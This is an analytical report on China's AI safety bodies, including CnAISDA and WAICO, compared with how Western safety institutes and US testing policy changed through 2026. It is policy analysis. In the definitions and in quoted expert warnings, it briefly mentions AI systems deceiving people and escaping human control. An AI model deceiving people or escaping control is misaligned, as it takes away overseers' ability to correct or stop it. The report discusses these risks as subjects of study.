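# Chinese AI safety bodies since 2025: safety capacity or diplomatic positioning?

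## What is an AI safety institute, and who handles AI safety in China?

Between February 2025 and July 2026, China launched three initiatives on AI safety and governance. On 11 February 2025, a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. It was listed among the official side events as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). On 26 July 2025, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the yearly World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. It also proposed a global organization for AI cooperation, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia,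 signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

These initiatives could be the start of a real ability to find dangerous AI systems and act on them. They could also be a way for China to gain standing, partners and influence over international rules while the US and British governments were dropping "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Both could be true. Judging this requires knowing what a safety institute is for and which Chinese bodies have the expertise and the power.

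### The first institutes

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that works to understand and reduce risks from AI, often by testing advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three are technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

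Testing models is the core of an AI safety institute's work. Evaluators check, for instance, whether a model could help a novice mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Because the testing methods are still new, the institutes also research how to test. Some of their research concerns "safety cases", which are structured arguments from a developer for why its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The institutes also help write standards, meaning guidelines and protocols that developers can follow, and act as go-betweens for governments, companies and foreign counterparts.

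Britain set the pattern for AI safety institutes. In April 2023 its government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, and in November 2023 it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at around £100 million, compared with $10 million for the American one, which had about a dozen staff.

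China attended the Bletchley summit despite fierce opposition to its invitation. A vice-minister of science and technology led its delegation, and China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China was not among the ten members that launched an international network of institutes in San Francisco a year later. It had no institute at the time, which DigiChina considers at least part of the reason.

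The institutes deal mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of society-wide harm, such as an epidemic from a pathogen that a model helped someone design. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. This matters especially for China because many of the leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese, as *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out. Safety testing after an open-weight model's release is too late to keep the model out of circulation.

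### One word for safety and security

Mandarin uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". It appears in the terms for national security and cybersecurity, and one of Xi Jinping's core messages is that China must balance anquan with development. Chinese officials can use the word without specifying which sense they mean, but an English translator has to choose, and the choice changes what the text seems to promise. A pledge to make AI "safe" sounds like a pledge that models will not help terrorists or escape human control. Translated as "secure", the same pledge could be about hackers or about keeping unwelcome political content off the internet.

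Considerable evidence supports the political reading. Communist Party texts often call for AI that is anquan, reliable and controllable. Historically, that phrase referred mostly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, according to an analysis cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024). The China Media Project examined standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025 in the name of AI anquan. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

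But anquan covers more than censorship. Over roughly two years, the regulator and the bodies under it have widened their focus to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the hazards of AI agents, according to the policy analyst Matt Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* An official risk framework of September 2025 covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Often the same document covers both censorship and these other risks. The "safety and values" section of FlagEval, a Chinese testing platform, checks whether a model slanders the Party and whether it would help with a cyberattack.

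The risks that a Chinese text lists under anquan are the only reliable guide to what it covers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates the word as "safety/security", without choosing between the two.

### Who does what in China

No Chinese agency has both the technical skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar gap in Washington. The table lists the main Chinese bodies.

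| Body | Rank | Role in AI safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo | Top leadership of the Communist Party | Its members oversee the agencies below, partly through party commissions | Asia Society |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Office of a party commission that Xi's chief of staff chairs | Main regulator; writes and enforces the binding AI rules | Sheehan |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Government ministry | Industrial uses of AI; technical support for the CAC's rules | Sheehan |
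| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research institute under the industry ministry | Tests models and manages a large industry alliance | Elmgren and Guest |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planner, known as a "super ministry" | Coordinates AI policy across ministries, under an arrangement never made public | Sheehan |
| Foreign ministry | Government ministry, without the rank to direct the others | Speaks for China in international AI talks | Asia Society |
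| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee, subordinate to the CAC | Writes AI safety standards and the official risk framework | Sheehan |
| Tsinghua University | Leading science and engineering university | Policy research, advice to officials, dialogue with foreign experts | Singer and colleagues |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institution | AI research, safety benchmarks and a widely used testing platform | Elmgren and Guest |
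| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Research institute with city and central government money | Develops large models, runs FlagEval, hosts international meetings | Elmgren and Guest |
| Concordia AI | Beijing-based organization with no official rank | Reports on Chinese safety work, tests models, links Chinese and foreign experts | Asia Society |

Foreigners tend to meet people from the less powerful bodies in this table. Sheehan observes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power inside the system, while the powerful often lack the experience or the wish to talk. The CAC is the clearest example of a powerful but largely domestic body, with its roots in the control of online content. Companies need its review before they can offer a generative AI product to the public, and Elmgren and Guest expect that it would make the decision if China ever blocked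 a model on safety grounds.

Concordia AI warrants a different caution because it takes part in the work it reports on. Much of what outsiders read in English about Chinese AI safety comes from its newsletters.

Professors have more influence on Chinese AI policy than their formal rank suggests. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, bringing technical knowledge and news of foreign debates and frequently advising senior leaders. Some agencies depend on this help. The foreign ministry, for example, has no staff who could assess a frontier model, so it relies on outside experts such as Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's dean, Xue Lan, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. University presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones and probably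 makes academics' advice easier to accept.

It is hard to say how much the advice affects policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an intense academic debate that seems to have limited influence on policy. A Tsinghua professor's warning about human extinction is therefore some evidence of what Chinese leaders are hearing, but rather weak evidence that they will act on it.

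### Six tests of safety capacity

Safety capacity is the ability to find dangerous properties of AI systems and get something done about them. A body has it to the extent that:

1. it has its own staff and money;
2. it has access to models, ideally before their release;
3. it publishes results in enough detail for others to check;
4. its findings can change or delay a release;
5. it is independent of the developers it tests and of ministries with a stake in the outcome;
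6. its work is useful beyond one country.

The point about staff and money matters most for networks, which can simply add a name and a website to existing work. Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the projects listed by an earlier "Chinese AI Safety Network" of 2024 resulted from the network or whether its member institutions would have done them anyway. Being a network does not disqualify a body, though, since Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organizations.

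No institute would pass a test that strictly required power over releases. The first institutes had no regulatory powers, and the American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary arrangements and cannot stop a launch. A fairer test is whether anyone in the system, including a regulator, acts on what the testers find. China is unusual because the CAC can already keep models off the market, a power CAISI lacks. It has yet to be shown that the CAC would use this power if testers found, for example, that a model could help with biological weapons.

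Western institutes don't easily meet the publication standard either. Asia Society notes that US officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public evaluation reports while a new executive order took effect.

Independence is a matter of degree everywhere. Critics of the first institutes worried that the close industry ties that gave them access might also make them less impartial. Chinese bodies have ties to the state as well. CAICT answers to the ministry that promotes the industry, and the Beijing Academy both builds and evaluates models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is a middle case. The Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the study, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. Those are good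 terms, but a tester that depends on commissions still has an incentive to keep developers willing to hire it.

A test's usefulness abroad depends largely on which sense of anquan it serves. A sound method for measuring whether a model helps with cyberattacks is as useful to other countries as it is to China, but a question bank on core socialist values is of little use to anyone else.

A body that existed mainly for diplomatic positioning would put its effort into declarations, forums and recruiting members. It would time its announcements to summits and address foreigners first. Elmgren and Guest doubted the importance of the 2024 network partly because its website existed only in English. Such a body would not change what Chinese developers had to do before a launch.

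Such traces do not rule out real capacity. Cooperation with foreign counterparts is one of the core functions of the first institutes, and Britain announced its own at a summit it organized. Good test results make other governments more likely to listen, so a government that wants influence has a reason to pay for competent testers. Diplomacy can also build capacity, when experts who represent their country abroad bring home methods and arguments. People inside one body may also want different things from it. Singer and colleagues judge that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the experts who built it appear genuinely worried about catastrophe.

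## How far did Western governments step back from AI safety?

On the day CnAISDA launched at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president told the same summit to worry less about safety. The United States did partly step back from AI safety in 2025, just as China was entering the field. Britain and the European Union stepped back much less, and in 2026 the US government expanded its review of new models.

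### What governments said

In a speech on 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He also conceded that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a line Hodges (2025) quoted approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Vance's complaint was mainly about regulation, and the US government went on to take roughly that position, opposing regulation while still testing models.

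China signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did France, India and the EU. The United States and Britain refused. Unlike Vance, the British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The statement contained little about catastrophic risk, so China's signature and Britain's refusal are weak evidence of how committed each government is to safety.

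The White House released the US AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China released its own Action Plan. The US plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which says that too many of these bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. But the plan also gives CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and it recommends research on how to understand and control AI systems.

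The United States then took a harder line abroad. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, flatly rejected global governance of AI. In July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva for all 193 member states, and the United States sent only working-level officials. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American speaker stressed adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

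### What changed with the names

| Body | Earlier name | Later name | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |
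| American institute, again | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By October 2026 |

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and it gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. In July 2025 it also launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, which makes it hard to argue that the institute had lost interest in loss of control. Its agenda was narrower but still included catastrophic risks. The change of name might not be apparent in Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

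The American change went further, giving the US institute a more openly competitive role than its British counterpart. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, he said that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the center to test models and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It also took on assessing rival countries' AI, and in September 2025 it published an unfavorable evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

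Testing for catastrophic misuse has continued. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says that CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and traces the testing process to the Biden administration. The British institute works on nearly the same dangers.

The latest American renaming is a good reason not to read much into names. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The only consultation the order cited was a poll of Trump's followers on social media. Within two weeks, press reports were calling the center CAISSI.

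The international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. Britain became coordinator of the network, which the United States had chaired first. The ten members stayed the same: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was still not a member. Canada and Singapore still have "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

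The network kept producing technical work under its new name. Around its 2026 meeting in Seoul, it completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how to choose benchmarks and how to record results and make them comparable. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means drawing out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate its abilities. It builds on earlier guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American center. American expertise was thus still useful to the network even as American officials rejected global governance.

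### Money and memberships

The American center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The American figure is the same as in 2024, so the budget looks frozen rather than cut. But the center now has agreements with more developers, so the same money buys less testing per model. Even OpenAI, whose models the center examines, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

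The center has also struggled to keep staff. Officials fired a new director within days of his appointment in April 2026. His replacement resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. As of early November, the head of NIST was also acting director of the center. The British government could replace "safety" with "security" without much harm to the work, but turnover like this at a small organization probably does more damage than any name change.

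The United States cut back more clearly on diplomacy. The State Department cut staff who worked on cyber diplomacy during its 2025 reorganization. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organizations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build up their cyber defenses. He also withdrew the country from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Neither body tests AI models, so these departures are weak evidence about safety capacity. But American officials lost places to meet governments that China also wants as partners.

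The withdrawals did not extend to the network of institutes. AISI still listed the United States as a member after the Seoul meeting, though the listing does not show how much the American center contributes.

Washington also continued its AI diplomacy, focusing on trade and supply chains. Its main vehicle was Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on chips, AI and rare earths. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on "AI opportunity" at a summit in June 2026, and ten new partners, including Germany and the EU, joined Pax Silica. More countries signed the statement than signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks later, though a joint statement demands less of a government than membership of an organization. Countries could still partner with the United States on AI in mid-2026 if the partnership was about economic growth.

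### The American reviews of 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a 2023 order by Joe Biden that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. This was probably the most important American step back, because it removed a legal duty, and the measures Washington introduced in 2026 are voluntary.

The change of course became visible in May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the US AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). "Pivot" fairly describes the White House's attitude, but the May agreements extended an existing testing arrangement from two companies to five.

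On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on innovation and security in advanced AI. It sets up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) will run classified benchmarks. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before release, though CAISI's agreements of the previous month make it doubtful that the order was the first.

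Tanner and colleagues are less impressed, noting that the order does not directly mention testing and states no evaluative purpose for the 30-day window beyond deciding whether a model is covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency take the lead, while NIST has only a consultative role. In August it was still unclear whether this access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. The two readings are compatible, because the NSA's benchmarks could show that a model is powerful enough to count as "covered" without anyone then judging whether it is safe to release.

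Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The administration wanted an early look at powerful models, but it also wanted their makers to put fewer restrictions on government use.

Secrecy has made the new system hard to judge. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process were confidential. In August members of Congress began asking why the American center had stopped publishing its evaluations. Washington was therefore getting access to more models while telling the public less about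 them. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, and withhold only sensitive material such as data on weapons or ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

Control of the center moved closer to the president in the autumn. In October the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month Trump made the director of national intelligence his AI czar. ABC News reported that by November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared findings might be softened to please the industry. Others expected the center to gain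 prominence and perhaps money. Either way, the arrangement weakens any simple contrast between independent Western testers and Chinese laboratories that answer to ministries.

On 29 September Trump also signed a voluntary accord with leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already doing some of these things (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. The text leaves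 room for turning the steps into law later. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

Washington has also limited foreign access to some American models. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing on the summer's summits, wrote in July 2026 of an "embargo" on Anthropic's latest models and argued that it would hurt American hopes of exporting AI. Such a limit can keep a dangerous capability from some foreign users, but it doesn't make the model safer for those who still have access, and it gives other countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

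### Congress and the Paris Call

Several members of Congress wanted more than voluntary promises. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte's office, proposed federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later in June, the House science committee advanced another Obernolte bill, which would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Being established in law would matter more for CAISI than another agreement with a developer, because the center had little money and had already been through two changes of administration policy.

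Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by mid-September Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would have given Washington something like the power over releases that China's CAC already has, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill.

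*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked a separate bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, who vowed to keep pushing for it. These efforts show that members of both parties wanted stronger government review, but they had not yet given the American center any power to stop a launch.

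The United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, while China signed it. Neither country signed the Paris Call of November 2026, a declaration on AI safety and security, so China cannot be assumed to sign whatever the United States rejects.

### The European Union's different course

The EU has relied more on law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. These requirements began to apply in August 2025, when the American system was still entirely voluntary. The European Commission also took part in the network of institutes and, unlike Britain, signed the Paris statement.

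Europe loosened some of its plans. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems by 16 months, though Tanner and colleagues note that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. "High-risk" here refers mostly to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so the delay is a real concession to industry but mainly affects people exposed to those uses. It is poor evidence that Europe had stopped worrying about catastrophic risk from frontier models.

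### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States has pulled back from AI safety diplomacy, but Western governments still test AI models. Washington dropped a binding reporting duty, left international bodies and refused to join common declarations. Its pre-release reviews cover more developers than in 2024, but they are voluntary for companies and the public sees little of the results. Britain and the international network mostly changed names, though Britain also decided not to cover bias and free speech. The EU kept its binding rules for frontier models but made concessions elsewhere.

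Whether or not this influenced Beijing's decisions, it meant that a Chinese body trying to convene governments or recruit members for a new organization faced less American competition on safety than it would have in 2024. But a body that wanted to lead the world in testing still had to compete with a British institute that had roughly eight times the American center's budget, and with a network that was already writing shared methods without China.

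## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and what has it done?

CnAISDA is a network of eight Chinese institutions whose stated purpose is to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Some of these institutions test AI models, but the network itself has no known staff or budget and is not known to have run any tests. Much of its influence comes from a few well-connected experts, some of whom were warning about human extinction from AI well before China had such a body.

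### How it came about

The first public support for a Chinese AI safety institute came in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several Chinese panelists expressed enthusiasm for the idea in response to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute. Singer and colleagues, whose Carnegie study of CnAISDA draws on dozens of interviews, found no earlier sign that China might create such an institute. They think the British and American institutes gave worried Chinese experts a model and a reason to want their own.

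A month later, the Communist Party gave these experts an opening at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the Party's economic and social course for five years. The leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal among public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks it covered. In an explainer, officials mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily* and called for research on "frontier safety technology". Over the following months, several groups appeared to be trying to become an AI safety institute, though nobody had promised one.

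Shanghai's city government set up the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July 2024, as a partnership between part of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a local center that tests and certifies information security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Beijing followed on 3 September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, headed it, and Wei Kai, who ran AI research at CAICT, was deputy director. Beijing-AISI had ambitions beyond the city, but the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University reports that a municipal economic bureau supervises it.

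Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, whose importance Elmgren and Guest doubted. There was plenty of competition within China. China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reported that on the day Beijing-AISI was established, he told a seminar in Beijing that AI safety governance was not about countries competing for international influence.

That same month, Zeng showed a slide in a speech at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. The name is an exact translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA used five months later. DigiChina also found an earlier website with the same Chinese name. It named no people or member organizations, and the Internet Archive first captured it in September 2024. Either the official plan was already well advanced, or the eventual founders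 took over a name that Zeng was already using. In October and early November, experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its equivalent of an AI safety institute.

The association launched in Paris on 11 February 2025. More than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which helped organize the event. Carnegie gives the event's title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", while the institute gives its theme as progress in AI technology and its application. The speeches covered both safety and applications. The director of an industry ministry laboratory talked about AI in farming, business and health care, and Tegmark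 argued that powerful AI systems should have to pass strict safety tests before deployment, much as medicines do.

### The eight founders

CnAISDA is centered at Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number and where three of the four people most closely involved in building it are based. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, another founder, co-organized the Paris launch. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributes Zeng Yi and his research on AI ethics and safety. The network also includes Peking University, another leading university, though it has had little visible part in the network's public work.

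Three founders have experience testing models: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Beijing Academy also regularly hosts foreign experts, but in March 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts American trade with it.

The eighth founder, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), is a surprising member. It has had only a small role in international AI policy. CCID sits under the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the national semiconductor association, and provides testing and other services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it could provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or could represent the development side and balance the safety experts. The second role would fit the network's name.

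IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the online summary of a 2024 study by Elmgren and Guest, identified the five Chinese bodies that most resembled a safety institute. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and Tsinghua's governance institute later became part of CnAISDA. The fifth, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, did not. None of CnAISDA's eight founders belongs to the CAC, so the association has no obvious route to the one agency that can keep a model off the Chinese market.

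Beijing-AISI and the new Shanghai safety laboratory are not founders either, but the people behind them are still involved. CnAISDA's website lists Zeng Yi and Wei Kai among its leaders, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory joined in its own right. When an audience in Paris asked why China had no institute, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, replied that many departments, institutions and companies already worked on AI safety and that a network let everyone participate, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Carnegie adds that a network spared the government from picking a winner. Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events at the Paris summit, saw a possible lack of unified leadership and a government that had not yet decided what it wanted. These explanations are compatible, and after months of rival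 bids, a network was probably the easiest option for everyone to accept.

### Four people and their warnings

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. At WAIC in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that if we do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated." MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his June 2025 warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". He also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according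 to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, speaks less vividly and thinks more about institutions. In 2021 an expert committee he chaired published ethical norms that required AI to stay under human control at all times. In 2024 he and Yao co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". On a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Xue complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented.

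Zeng Yi has been the most explicit about extinction. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause it in both the short and long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In a 2024 interview he said a superintelligence might "see humans as humans see ants". On the panel with Sanders, he said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence from bringing catastrophe.

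Fu Ying is the group's diplomat and its most prominent public spokesperson, although Carnegie did not find her on CnAISDA's website. The day before the launch, she recalled telling Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt in 2019 that if countries turned advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand." In the same remarks she accused the United States of damaging the atmosphere for cooperation. She also defended open-source AI against the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worries that bad actors will misuse it. Fu's concern about AI may be real, but she was also making China's case.

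Yao and Zeng are harder to dismiss as spokesmen because they gave their starkest warnings before CnAISDA existed, and Yao gave one of his at China's flagship AI conference. Concordia AI reported that in July 2025 Yao, Xue and Fu all signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. MIRI compiled its memo to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI, so the quotations in it are a favorable selection, but they cover three years and several audiences.

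### The six-point initiative

CnAISDA's main founding text is a short "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which the founders shared at the Paris event. It has six points:

1. The United Nations should be the central platform for AI governance, with safety institutes leading dialogue on common risks and sharing good practice. The international community should know about the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
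2. Countries should cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organized crime.
3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.
4. Research bodies, companies and governments should share information on safety standards, regulation and technology.
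5. Governments should support international research networks and expert panels that identify and assess AI risks.
6. Leading AI countries should help others with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing.

The third point goes well beyond what most governments were saying in early 2025. When France and India announced their own institutes that January, neither mentioned that people might lose control of advanced AI. But in the Chinese version of this point, the founders call for "early warning" (预警) about such systems and, unlike in the English version, do not mention thresholds. The difference matters because a warning can rest on anyone's judgment, while a threshold is a line fixed in advance, such as a score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Developers or governments can agree to act when a model crosses that line.

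Loose translation is a more likely explanation for the differences between the Chinese and English versions than the founders promising foreigners more than they promised at home. The fifth point promises more in Chinese, giving the expert group the job of "testing and evaluation" (测试评估), where the English has only "assessment".

The first point would be the hardest for China to carry out, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The initiative does not address this problem or set any deadlines, and the founders did not commit to testing any model, publishing any result or setting any of the red lines. Most of the requests are directed at other governments and the "international community".

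### Two names and an unclear sponsor

The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that China may be trying to stress safety abroad while keeping development first at home. They also suggest that "association" may have been a way to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes, which then had "safety" in its name.

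The people closest to the project did not use the official English name consistently at first, which weakens the first theory, that the name was a careful message to foreigners. The day after the launch, Tsinghua's own institute published an English report that called the body the "China AI Development and Safety Association", with development first. Fu Ying called it a "Network" in an English newspaper article. By July 2026 Tsinghua was using the official English name.

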